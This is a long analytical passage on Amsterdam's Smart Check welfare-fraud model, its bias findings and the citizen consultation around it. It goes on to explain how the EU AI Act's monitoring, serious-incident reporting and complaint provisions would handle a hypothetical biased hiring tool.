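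The analysts had reweighted the model to correct only for nationality. Before the pilot, it looked fairer than the caseworkers and was 20% more accurate than them in internal tests. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse after the reweighting. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

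### The live pilot and the decision to stop

The city ran the pilot in 2023, from April to July by its own account and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. It referred more people to investigators than the old method had, and was no better at identifying the cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, as the last row of the table shows.

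MIT Technology Review reports that a caseworker reviewed each application at the same time as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports instead writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's description of the pilot fits this second account better, since its staff checked applications after the model had labelled them. If that account is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers is based on a comparison with their earlier handling of different applications.

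The reversal of the bias is also less certain than it looks, because neither account gives a margin of error. If the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, about 160 people, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged roughly 88 women and 72 men. Chance could easily produce that difference. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged a quarter of applicants.

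De Koning said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he and others on the project wanted about 12 more months of testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot showing enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

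Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds the decision difficult because the old process has biases too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the members had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times as of June 2025.

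### Which objections a better score could have answered

Some of the objections were testable predictions. Van der Vliet says the Council did not want the pilot partly because of possible discrimination. She also wanted to know whether the system would work to her advantage, which depends partly on how many blameless people it would send to investigators. If the model had flagged fewer people and made mistakes equally often for every group, that would have largely addressed both concerns.

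The pilot's failure does not show that the Council had special insight, because a group that distrusts such systems from the start will be right whenever one fails. There is also no sign that the Council's members foresaw which groups the live model would treat worse.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The city could have tested for bias in some of these subgroups, but each further division leaves fewer people in the group, and soon there are too few to measure bias reliably.

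A more accurate model would have helped answer the Council's proportionality objection but would not have settled it. In Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, the city defended the model's proportionality by arguing that it was better than staff at judging which applications needed checking, so fewer people would face needless investigations. The pilot undermined that argument, which compares the model with caseworkers. The Council was instead comparing the intrusion with the size of the problem. Even with a much better model, the city would have scored every applicant to find the few whose applications were wrong, and somebody would have had to decide whether that was acceptable.

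This central objection would be hard to place in a FRIA under the AI Act. A wrongful investigation is a specific risk of harm, so it belongs under element (d) of Article 27(1), but none of the six elements covers whether using the system is proportionate. That question belongs in the DPIA, so a city that consulted people only for its FRIA might hear this objection and have no obvious place to record it.

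Henk Kroon, who helps recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that errors would become harder to correct. Greater accuracy might make this worse, since officials would have less reason to doubt the score. A good complaints procedure is a more natural remedy, though it may do little for trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change the basic opposition of those affected. An appeal can still correct a wrong decision for someone who distrusts the system.

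De Zwart questioned whether a city may use past behaviour at all to predict what its citizens will do. He also asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of paperwork and its own distrust of recipients. These objections concern the project's purpose, so testing the model could not resolve them. They resemble the "zero questions" that ENNHRI wants deployers to ask before they buy a system. Amsterdam first presented Smart Check to the Council about two years after design work began. By the end, the city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on Deloitte.

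### What the public record kept

Smart Check also went through the Dutch human rights and algorithms assessment, known as IAMA. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register lists the IAMA beside a DPIA and other checks. It links to the DPIA but not the IAMA, so readers can't tell from it what the IAMA concluded. De Zwart cites the assessment as an example of the city doing everything that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still continuing with a bad idea.

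The entry, last changed in September 2025, doesn't mention the Participation Council. It marks the model as out of use but still lists superior judgement among the model's advantages and omits the pilot's results. Another city page, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation. It credits the Council with "valuable input" and notes that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but omits that the Council had asked the city to stop.

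Someone who relied on these pages would think the consultation had gone smoothly. FRIA summaries in the EU database could mislead readers in the same way. In Amsterdam, the letter became widely known because reporters interviewed the people involved.

Published cases are also a selective sample, because organisations that assess their systems least carefully have the least to publish. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam released its code and documents as soon as reporters asked, when it was confident that the model was fair. The reporters had needed more than a year to obtain similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

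### The Catalan use cases

Catalonia's data protection authority published cases more deliberately. It presented a FRIA model to the Catalan parliament in January 2025, developed in a project that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero led with public and private organisations, according to DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025). The authority calls it the first FRIA model applied to real use cases. These cover human resources, medical research, social services and education.

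The Croatian version of the guide, *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), lists its authors' employers as three universities, the bank CaixaBank and the town council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat, which are the kinds of organisation that build, use or study such systems. In an entry for an international award, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) wrote that the main lessons about staffing were to involve internal experts throughout and to use teams with expertise in AI, fundamental rights and risk management. These recommendations address the lack of skills that FRA found, but they do not call for involving the people whom the system affects.

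An award entry is naturally favourable to the project it describes. The authority could cite the model's adoption by the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities. This shows that other public bodies find the model usable, but not that assessors using it find more risks or that anyone changed a system because of an assessment.

### Who receives an invitation

Amsterdam had a standing body to consult because Article 47 of the Dutch Participation Act requires municipalities to let welfare recipients or their representatives give early advice on policy. A city that buys a hiring tool will rarely have a similar body representing rejected applicants.

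Standing bodies also have weaknesses. Smart Check screened new applications, but the Participation Council consisted of existing recipients, advocates and others. A first-time applicant, perhaps one who spoke little Dutch, might have raised problems that experienced members no longer noticed. But van der Vliet had decades of experience as an advocate for women on welfare, and a first-time applicant is unlikely to have known what share of applications was fraudulent.

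Amsterdam's guidelines describe other ways of reaching people. The city's research department has a panel of residents who signed up to answer surveys, which gives high response rates from people who are already interested. In May 2023 a partner organisation, Digital Rights House, went to parks and community centres and interviewed residents about the city's use of algorithms. The interviews reached only a handful of people, but they were people who would not otherwise have thought of taking part.

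Researchers face the same difficulty. FRA supplemented its study with a few focus groups and interviews with rights holders about AI in education, employment and law enforcement. It held none on asylum or public benefits, where people often depend on the authority assessing them and may have good reason to keep quiet.

### Whether replies change decisions

In Amsterdam, consultation changed the model's design but not the decision to test it on real applicants. The city removed variables at the Council's request but continued the project for 20 months after the Council told it to stop. Groot Wassink ended the project after seeing the pilot's results. He said fear of criticism played some part in his decision, and the Council's opposition may have added to that fear.

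Elected politicians had little more influence. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking for a vote.

It is also unclear whether the changes improved the model. Nobody compared it with a version that kept age and the other variables, so the Council's advice might have reduced the bias, increased it or made no difference. The evidence on consultation generally has the same gap. To measure what consultation adds, two teams would have to assess the same system, only one of them after speaking to affected people, and then compare the risks they found. None of the cases here included such a comparison.

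The city's guidelines say that residents' input can change an algorithm's variables or shape wider policy, but that some decisions will not follow it. They advise officials to tell residents from the start what they can influence. If stopping Smart Check was never an option in 2021, officials should have told the Participation Council so before its first meeting.

Amsterdam has since replaced the Council. The city council abolished it in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, according to the decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The mayor and aldermen had proposed this within weeks of the end of the pilot, but the decision doesn't mention Smart Check and there is no evidence of a connection.

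Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for the Participation Council's successor. The city executive appoints the members, and former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The official reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who had experience of Smart Check. The city's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, an amendment from October 2025, guarantees clients or their organisations at least six seats on a council of up to twelve.

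The new body can give advice unprompted. When the executive asks for advice, the body has six weeks to reply, the same period the European Parliament wanted for consultation on FRIAs, and can extend this once by up to four weeks. The executive must expressly consider any advice that arrives on time, but it does not have to follow the advice or give written reasons for not following it.

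## What deployers observe once a system is in use

Amsterdam learned how Smart Check treated real applicants only when it ran the model on them. Deployers under the AI Act will often be in the same position, because the provider completes its conformity assessment before any of them uses the system. Suppose that eight months after the council starts using its hiring tool, a clerk notices and records in a note that people returning from long sick leave keep appearing near the bottom of the list, even when they are well qualified.

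Her note can lead to a change in the program, but several people have to take it seriously first. The table traces the note through the articles of the AI Act, using Osborne Clarke's consolidated text.

| Step | Duty | What depends on judgement | How the note can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk notices a pattern | The council must monitor the system (Article 26(5)) and give oversight to competent, trained people (Article 26(2)) | What counts as odd | She sees too few cases, or trusts the ranking |
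| The council informs the provider | Yes, "where relevant" (Article 26(5)) | Whether the note is relevant | Her manager files it as a personnel matter |
| The provider analyses the note | It must collect, document and analyse relevant data (Article 72(2)) | Which data are relevant | The helpdesk closes it as a support request |
| The provider evaluates the risk | Yes (Article 9(2)(c)) | How probable and how severe the harm is | The provider decides that one note shows no risk |
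| The provider takes a measure | Yes, if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act (Article 20(1)) or the remaining risk is not acceptable (Article 9(5)) | What is acceptable | The provider accepts the risk |
| The provider repeats the conformity assessment | Yes, after a substantial modification (Article 43(4)) | Whether the change is substantial | The provider treats the change as minor |

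### What the council must look for

Article 26(5) requires the council to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The provider writes those instructions, so it strongly influences what its customers look for. Under Article 13(3), the instructions must cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may create risks, and the oversight measures. They don't have to list the kinds of observation a deployer should report. If the company's manual tells staff to check for missing files and slow responses, a council that checks for those can fairly argue that it has done its monitoring.

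The company would be in a weaker position than the council, because Article 14(4)(a) obliges it to supply the system in a form that lets overseers detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Since the system's only output is a ranking, a manual that never mentions odd rankings hardly meets that obligation.

Article 26(5) also requires the council to inform the provider "in accordance with Article 72", but Article 72 mentions deployers only as a possible source of data. It sets no form, deadline or threshold for informing the provider, and does not oblige the provider to reply. The closest thing to a guaranteed channel is Article 17(1)(j), which requires the provider's quality management system to cover communication with customers and other interested parties.

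Some deployers have lighter duties. A bank meets the monitoring obligation by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, which legislators did not write to address the concerns of rejected loan applicants. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, and Article 72(2) applies the same exception to the provider's monitoring. An officer's remark that a system keeps flagging the same few families could easily count as such data and be withheld.

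A note can also become harder to check over time. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. If the council deletes its logs after six months and a clerk notices the pattern after eight, the logs from the first recruitment rounds will be gone, and her note may be the only evidence from that period.

### Whether a written note is data on performance

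Article 3(25) of the Act defines post-market monitoring as everything providers do "to collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems". Article 72(2) is narrower and requires providers to gather "relevant data" on the system's performance that allow them to evaluate its continuing compliance with Section 2. A clerk's note is plainly experience gained from use, but a provider that wanted to ignore it would argue that it isn't data on performance.

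That argument is weak. The Act has no general definition of data, and Article 3(18) defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", which covers more than an accuracy score. If the company sells its program as a way to find the most suitable applicants, a report that it ranks suitable ones too low concerns that ability. The legislators also asked for numbers explicitly in other articles. Article 9(8) refers to "metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and Article 15 to accuracy metrics, while Article 72 uses neither term.

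Other observations are harder to classify. Suppose the clerk also writes that her colleagues have stopped opening applications ranked below fifty. The program may still be ranking well, so this is little evidence about performance in the narrow sense. But it is relevant to Section 2, because Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. An observation that applicants find the process humiliating would be even harder to classify. It is experience gained from use, but the provider could reasonably answer that no Section 2 requirement depends on it.

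Article 72(2) requires providers to collect data systematically. A provider that waits for emails isn't doing this, and the emails it gets will come from its most annoyed customers. To meet the requirement with written observations, it could send every deployer the same few questions each quarter, record who does not answer, and also use complaints from affected people.

### From the note to a change in the program

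Once the note is among the monitoring data, Article 9(2)(c) requires the provider to evaluate any new risk it suggests. The drafting leaves a small gap here, because Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the known and reasonably foreseeable risks identified under point (a) but does not mention those evaluated under point (c). The sensible reading is that a risk found through monitoring becomes a known risk at the next review, since Article 9 describes a continuous, regularly updated process. A provider that reviews its file once a year could still leave the sick leave problem unaddressed for months, unless the problem amounts to a breach of the Act, in which case Article 20 requires immediate correction.

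The company then has to choose between retraining the model so that gaps in employment no longer lower the rank and adding a paragraph to the manual that tells clerks to check applications with long gaps by hand. Article 9(5) favours retraining, because it lists eliminating or reducing risks through design first, as far as technically feasible, and information for deployers later. But adding the paragraph is cheaper and avoids a legal question about the retrained model.

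Retraining requires a new conformity assessment if it counts as a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with Section 2 or modifies its intended purpose. The more natural reading is that a change in how the model ranks people can affect compliance for better or worse, and somebody should check which, though a company could argue that a repair restores compliance and so doesn't "affect" it. For the hiring tool, the company would again do the checking, because its area uses internal control. Providers of systems that keep learning after release can avoid a new assessment for changes they specified in advance in the technical documentation.

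The council should be careful about repairing the program itself, because under Article 25(1)(b) a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's obligations, and informing the company is much less work.

The incentives are worse for older systems. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that the exemption for systems already on the market covers every unit of a type and model once the provider has sold the first one. A version first sold in 2026 can therefore be sold to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design stays the same. If a company learns from a private employer that its old program penalises sick leave, it may have to bring the whole system into line with the Act if it redesigns the model, but can remain exempt if it leaves the fault in place. Equality law still applies to the employer,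 but it does not require anyone to complete a risk file.

### The monitoring template becomes voluntary

Article 72(3) requires providers to base their monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to adopt an implementing act with a template for the plan and a list of what it must include. Implementing acts are binding, so if the list had included deployers' written observations, every provider of a high-risk system would have had to plan how to collect them.

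The 2026 amendment removed this power. The Commission must now publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to Annex III systems. In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council explain that the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that the change gives providers flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. They describe the template as voluntary. Article 72(4) still refers to providers "using the template" when they merge their AI monitoring with an existing plan under other product law, but this wording appears to be left over from the earlier version.

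Leaving a section of the template blank therefore does not in itself breach the Act. A market surveillance authority that wanted qualitative input would have to rely on Article 72(2) itself. It could argue that a plan based only on uptime and error counts does not gather what the provider needs to judge whether human oversight still works. The argument would be good, but the authority would have to make it for each provider separately.

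How much is lost through the change depends on what the Commission would have written. A binding list of metrics only would have been worse for qualitative evidence than no list, because providers could have cited it as the full extent of their duty. A voluntary template can still strongly influence small providers, who will probably copy it. Three months is a short time to do this, and a larger company will have designed its monitoring before the guidance appears.

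### Serious incidents

Deployers must report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

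A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer with the necessary changes. Otherwise, the provider makes the formal report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, subject to a final deadline.

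| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement (broadly, a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states) | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, including a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The 15-day period for reporting a serious incident starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. If a council using the system takes 12 days to tell the provider what its staff know, the provider could have only three days left to report. The provider may submit an incomplete first report and complete it later.

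After the report, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the company behind the hiring tool quietly retrained its model, it might destroy the only means of checking what the clerk saw. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also notify the bodies that enforce them, such as an equality body.

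Under the AI Act, providers of two kinds of system report only incidents that breach fundamental rights obligations. These are medical devices, which have their own surveillance system, and Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law.

The 2026 amendment also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds its hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, it normally reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the company's home country. For example, if a Spanish council had a problem with an Irish company's tool, the company would report it to the AI Office, which would inform the Irish authority. The Spanish authority would hear of it directly only from the council.

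### The Commission's draft guidance

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft clarifies definitions, gives practical examples and includes a reporting form. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it also covers overlaps with reporting duties under other EU laws.

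Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the purposes of reporting serious incidents under the European Commission's draft guidance. They include warning authorities early and holding providers and, to a degree, users accountable. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that the Commission wrote the guidance for deployers as well as providers.

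Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published it by early October 2026, and the postponement of the high-risk rules has made publication less urgent. Because the draft is not binding, the hardest question about fundamental rights has to be answered from the Act's own wording.

### Breaches that only a pattern reveals

Unlike most deaths, discrimination by a ranking program often has no specific date or place. Each rejected applicant gets an ordinary rejection that might have been correct. Only a comparison of many applications shows that the program ranked applicants lower for having taken sick leave, and by then it may have been doing so for a year.

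The definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover such a case, because it requires an "incident or malfunctioning". If performance means achieving the intended purpose, a program meant to find suitable applicants is malfunctioning when it systematically misses some of them, even though a company might say that it applied its model exactly as designed. The definition also covers malfunctions that lead "indirectly" to a breach, which matters here because the breach happens when the council rejects someone because of the ranking.

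It is harder to say when the council has "identified" the incident. Indirect discrimination is unlawful only if the employer cannot justify the practice, and a clerk cannot decide that. The clerk's note might start the fifteen days if reasonable suspicion is enough, but the council could wait for a court judgment if identification requires certainty about the law. The provider must report once a causal link is reasonably likely, which offers some guidance. However, that standard concerns what caused the breach, not how sure anyone must be that a breach occurred.

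The duty concerning risks is easier to apply to patterns. A deployer must act when it has "reason to consider" that using the system according to the instructions "may result" in a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1). That article uses the definition in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The council doesn't have to be certain or wait until a breach has occurred. If a few checks support the clerk's note, this duty is the one that most plausibly applies. The council would then have to inform the authority and the provider or distributor without undue delay, and stop using the program.

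### How much a clerk can see

This route depends on people noticing problems, which is hard when each person sees only a few cases. Suppose that a fair ranking would shortlist 30% of applicants with long sick leave, and the program shortlists only 15%. A clerk who handles 20 such applications in a year should see six people shortlisted and will typically see three. But even a fair ranking would shortlist three or fewer about 11% of the time, so although she has good reason to be suspicious, she has no good way to rule out chance.

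Ten councils, each with a clerk like her, would handle 200 such applications between them. About 30 people would reach the shortlist instead of 60, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 years of recruitment. Only the provider is in a position to hear from all ten councils, but it will hear nothing if each clerk waits until she is sure. Providers should therefore ask for weak suspicions as well as confirmed faults, and "where relevant" in Article 26(5) should be read as a low threshold for informing them.

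Clerks also see some mistakes much more easily than others. An unsuitable applicant at the top of the list gets an interview, which quickly reveals the error, but a suitable applicant ranked 180th is not interviewed, so the error goes unnoticed. In welfare fraud detection, the mistakes that harm blameless people are more visible, because an investigator who finds nothing wrong knows that the flag was mistaken. To find wrongly rejected applicants, a council would have to read a random sample of low-ranked applications in full. Article 26(5) does not require this unless the instructions for use provide for it.

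Good oversight can even hide a fault. If the clerk moves every wrongly ranked applicant up by hand, no harm or serious incident occurs and the shortlists look fair. The Act requires the provider to let her override the ranking but does not require her to record why. A one-line explanation of each override would take a few seconds to write and would probably be the most useful written evidence the provider could get from the council.

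Observers have biases too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did, and are unlikely to object when a model's output fits their assumptions. A recruiter who believes that a gap in a CV suggests unreliability will look at the clerk's pattern and conclude that the program is working correctly. Disagreement among a deployer's staff is therefore worth passing on.

Training could help, but the 2026 amendment weakened the general duty on AI literacy. According to its recital 8, providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. Under Article 26(2), people formally assigned to oversight must still have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the clerk who first notices the pattern may not be one of them.

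Another change in the same amendment makes her observation easier to check. To find out whether the program penalises illness, the council may need applicants' health data, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers if the processing is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply. Under those conditions, the council may test the clerk's suspicion, but Article 4a does not require it to.

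### Why a deployer may keep quiet

The obligation to suspend is the most obvious reason. If the council reports an Article 79(1) risk during a recruitment round, it has to stop using the program and read several hundred applications by hand. It can avoid this by describing the problem as a minor oddity, which it need only mention to the provider, or by deciding that the oddity isn't relevant.

Liability can also discourage written reports. The council is the employer, so a rejected applicant would normally bring her discrimination claim against it. A written report to the provider would show what the council knew and when, and an equality body could obtain it under Article 77. The council's lawyer may well prefer that it report by telephone rather than by email.

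The report could also expose the council's own mistakes. The company will ask whether staff followed the instructions, as Article 26(1) requires, and whether the input data were relevant and representative, which Article 26(4) makes the council's responsibility where it controls the data. Deployers may also have ordinary commercial reasons not to report. The council may depend on the supplier for the next five years, the manager who receives the note may have recommended the purchase, and a bank may not want a supplier that also serves its competitors to learn how its lending works.

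Failing to report a problem also carries risks. Breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines, although each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. A council that has the clerk's note on file and does nothing is in a worse legal position than one that reported it. But a council can also avoid having to choose by not looking for problems, and a regulator will find it easier to prove that someone ignored a note than that someone should have written one.

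Nobody yet knows how often deployers will give in to these incentives, because Article 26 will not apply before December 2027. Amsterdam stopped its pilot and published the results, but it had built the model itself and had no supplier to protect or blame. If the council does nothing, the clerk can complain to the market surveillance authority herself, because Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to do so.

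## Complaints from affected people

The woman the hiring tool ranked low can complain to the council, a market surveillance authority, an equality body, a data protection authority or a court. Of these routes, the AI Act created only the complaint to the market surveillance authority, but it also created a right to an explanation, which could help her use the others. The table shows what each recipient must do for her.

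| Route | Who may use it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own procedure | Whoever the deployer lets use it | Whatever the procedure promises; the Act sets no standard |
| Complaint to the market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has breached the Act | Take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedure |
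| Request for an explanation (Article 86) | A person subject to a harmful decision based on the output of most Annex III systems | The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equality body | Usually a person who believes she has suffered discrimination | Tell her whether it will pursue the complaint; its power to decide the case varies by country |
| Data protection authority (Article 77 of the GDPR) | A person whose data someone processes | Investigate as far as appropriate and tell her the progress and outcome |
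| Court | A person with a legal claim | Decide the case |

The council can fix the applicant's individual problem fastest, because it can reopen her application. Its FRIA must describe a complaint mechanism, but Article 27 does not specify how quickly the council must answer or whether it must look for a pattern across complaints. The Act does not require a private employer to have a complaint mechanism if the employer needs no FRIA.

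The person who answers a complaint may also know little about the program. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), the Dutch equality body, has warned that the staff who handle an organisation's complaints often work separately from the colleagues who understand AI, so feedback on a system may get too little attention. The council's personnel department can answer ten letters about sick leave correctly, one at a time, without telling the software company anything.

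### What Article 85 promises

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act can complain, even if they are not the victim. A trade union or a rival software company could also complain about the hiring tool. Complainants have to find the "relevant" authority, which is normally the financial supervisor for a bank's credit scoring and the data protection authority for most police systems.

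A person who complains under Article 85 gets little in return. The authority must take complaints into account "for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities" and follow procedures that it sets up itself, but the article does not require it to investigate her case, reach a decision or give reasons. An official who records her complaint in a register and uses the register to choose next year's inspections has arguably done everything the article requires. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, to which the article refers, similarly treats complaints as one kind of information that helps authorities choose which products to check.

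Data protection law gives complainants a much stronger position than Article 85 of the AI Act does. Under Article 78 of the GDPR, a person who has heard nothing from the data protection authority for three months can go to court. In a 2023 judgment involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that courts can fully review the authority's decision on a data protection complaint, and that such a complaint is not like a petition. A complaint under Article 85 is much closer to a petition, though national administrative law may still require the authority that receives it to answer, and the article leaves all other remedies open.

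Article 87 applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements, so authorities must normally give feedback to people the directive protects within three months. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including candidates who learn of one during recruitment. The clerk who noticed the sick leave pattern would therefore have a right to feedback, and the rejected applicant might have one too, but a mother whose benefits a program had stopped would not.

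### Asking for an explanation first

The applicant needs information to have grounds for a complaint. Article 86 lets her ask the council for "clear and meaningful explanations" if its decision relied on the program's output, had legal or similarly significant effects on her, and in her view harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline for the answer, excludes critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Because it concerns high-risk systems, in practice nobody can rely on it before December 2027.

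The GDPR already gives people a similar right when a decision is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed with different data. If the council told the rejected applicant that she would have ranked 12th instead of 180th without the gap in her CV, she would have something specific to complain about.

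She would still know nothing about the other applicants, and indirect discrimination is about how a practice affects a group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that even an initial case of indirect discrimination can be hard to establish because the discrimination can remain hidden. If she establishes one, the employer can still defend the practice as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Equality law may not help her if the program penalised something other than a protected characteristic, such as a long commute.

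Under EU equality law, a claimant only has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that, under the Court of Justice's case law, a lack of transparency can help to shift this burden of proof. In *Meister* (2012), a company had twice rejected a job applicant without an interview. The Court held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a court could count its refusal to give any information among the facts suggesting discrimination. A council that ignores a request under Article 86 may therefore strengthen the applicant's case against it.

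### How a complaint can reach an assessed system

Market surveillance authorities can still act on a complaint about a system that has passed its conformity assessment. Article 79(2) requires an authority to evaluate an AI system when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not define "sufficient". One letter about the hiring tool might not be enough, but a letter supported by the clerk's note and a warning in the council's FRIA probably would be.

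The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements, so it can go beyond the complaint. An official who starts from a complaint about one woman's sick leave can ask for the whole risk management file and check whether the company ever considered illness. Because the hiring tool went through internal control, this official may be the first outsider to read the file. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period, generally no more than 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

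The company may have met every requirement even though the harm is real, for example because it followed a harmonised standard that overlooks gaps in employment. Under Article 82, the authority must still require the operator of a compliant high-risk system to remove the risk, after consulting the relevant rights body. The presumption of conformity does not help the company, because the authority accepts that the system conforms. "Operator" also includes deployers, so the authority could order the council to open applications ranked below fifty.

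Authorities will probably use Article 82 sparingly, because the Commission must evaluate every national measure taken under it. The Commission evaluates a measure against a non-compliant system only if another member state objects or the Commission itself considers the measure contrary to EU law. An official who can find a breach of Section 2 therefore has a good reason to rely on that breach instead.

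Equality bodies and similar authorities can help an investigation by obtaining documents under Article 77. Before the 2026 amendment, they could request them directly from the company or the council. Now they depend on the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay but has no fixed deadline. According to recital 36, these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question operators directly. The change will therefore matter most in countries where those other powers are weak.

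The amendment also removed the article's restriction to Annex III systems, so an equality body could request documents on a medical device that works badly on darker skin.

If the documents do not show whether someone has infringed fundamental rights law, the equality body can make a reasoned request for technical testing of a high-risk system. Article 77(3) then requires the market surveillance authority to organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. This is probably the most useful provision for the applicant, who could never run such a test herself. She has no right to demand one, so she must first convince the equality body to request it.

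### Complaints to the AI Office

Complaints about an AI system mostly need to go to the Commission's AI Office when the system and its underlying general-purpose model come from the same company or corporate group. Under the amended Article 75(1), the Office also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for several areas, including AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

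The council would remain under national supervision, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the company built its hiring tool on its own model, the applicant would have to complain to the AI Office about the ranking, but to the national authority about the council's failure to tell her about it. She is unlikely to know whose model the tool uses.

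Article 75a(2) allows the AI Office to use its powers after an Article 85 complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. It can order the company to provide access to the system, explain it, and keep relevant documents. During an inspection, its officials can question staff and record their answers, so qualitative evidence may come from inside the company as well as from the complainant.

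The AI Office does not have to do any of this for the applicant. If a national authority asks it to assess a matter, however, it must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. She may do best to persuade her national authority to send a request, although the reply will go to her country's single point of contact, not to her. If a formal case follows, the company has a limited right to see the AI Office's file. The new articles give complainants no such right, but the AI Office must publish the main content of any decision that finds non-compliance or makes a company's commitments binding.

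### A student's complaint about exam software

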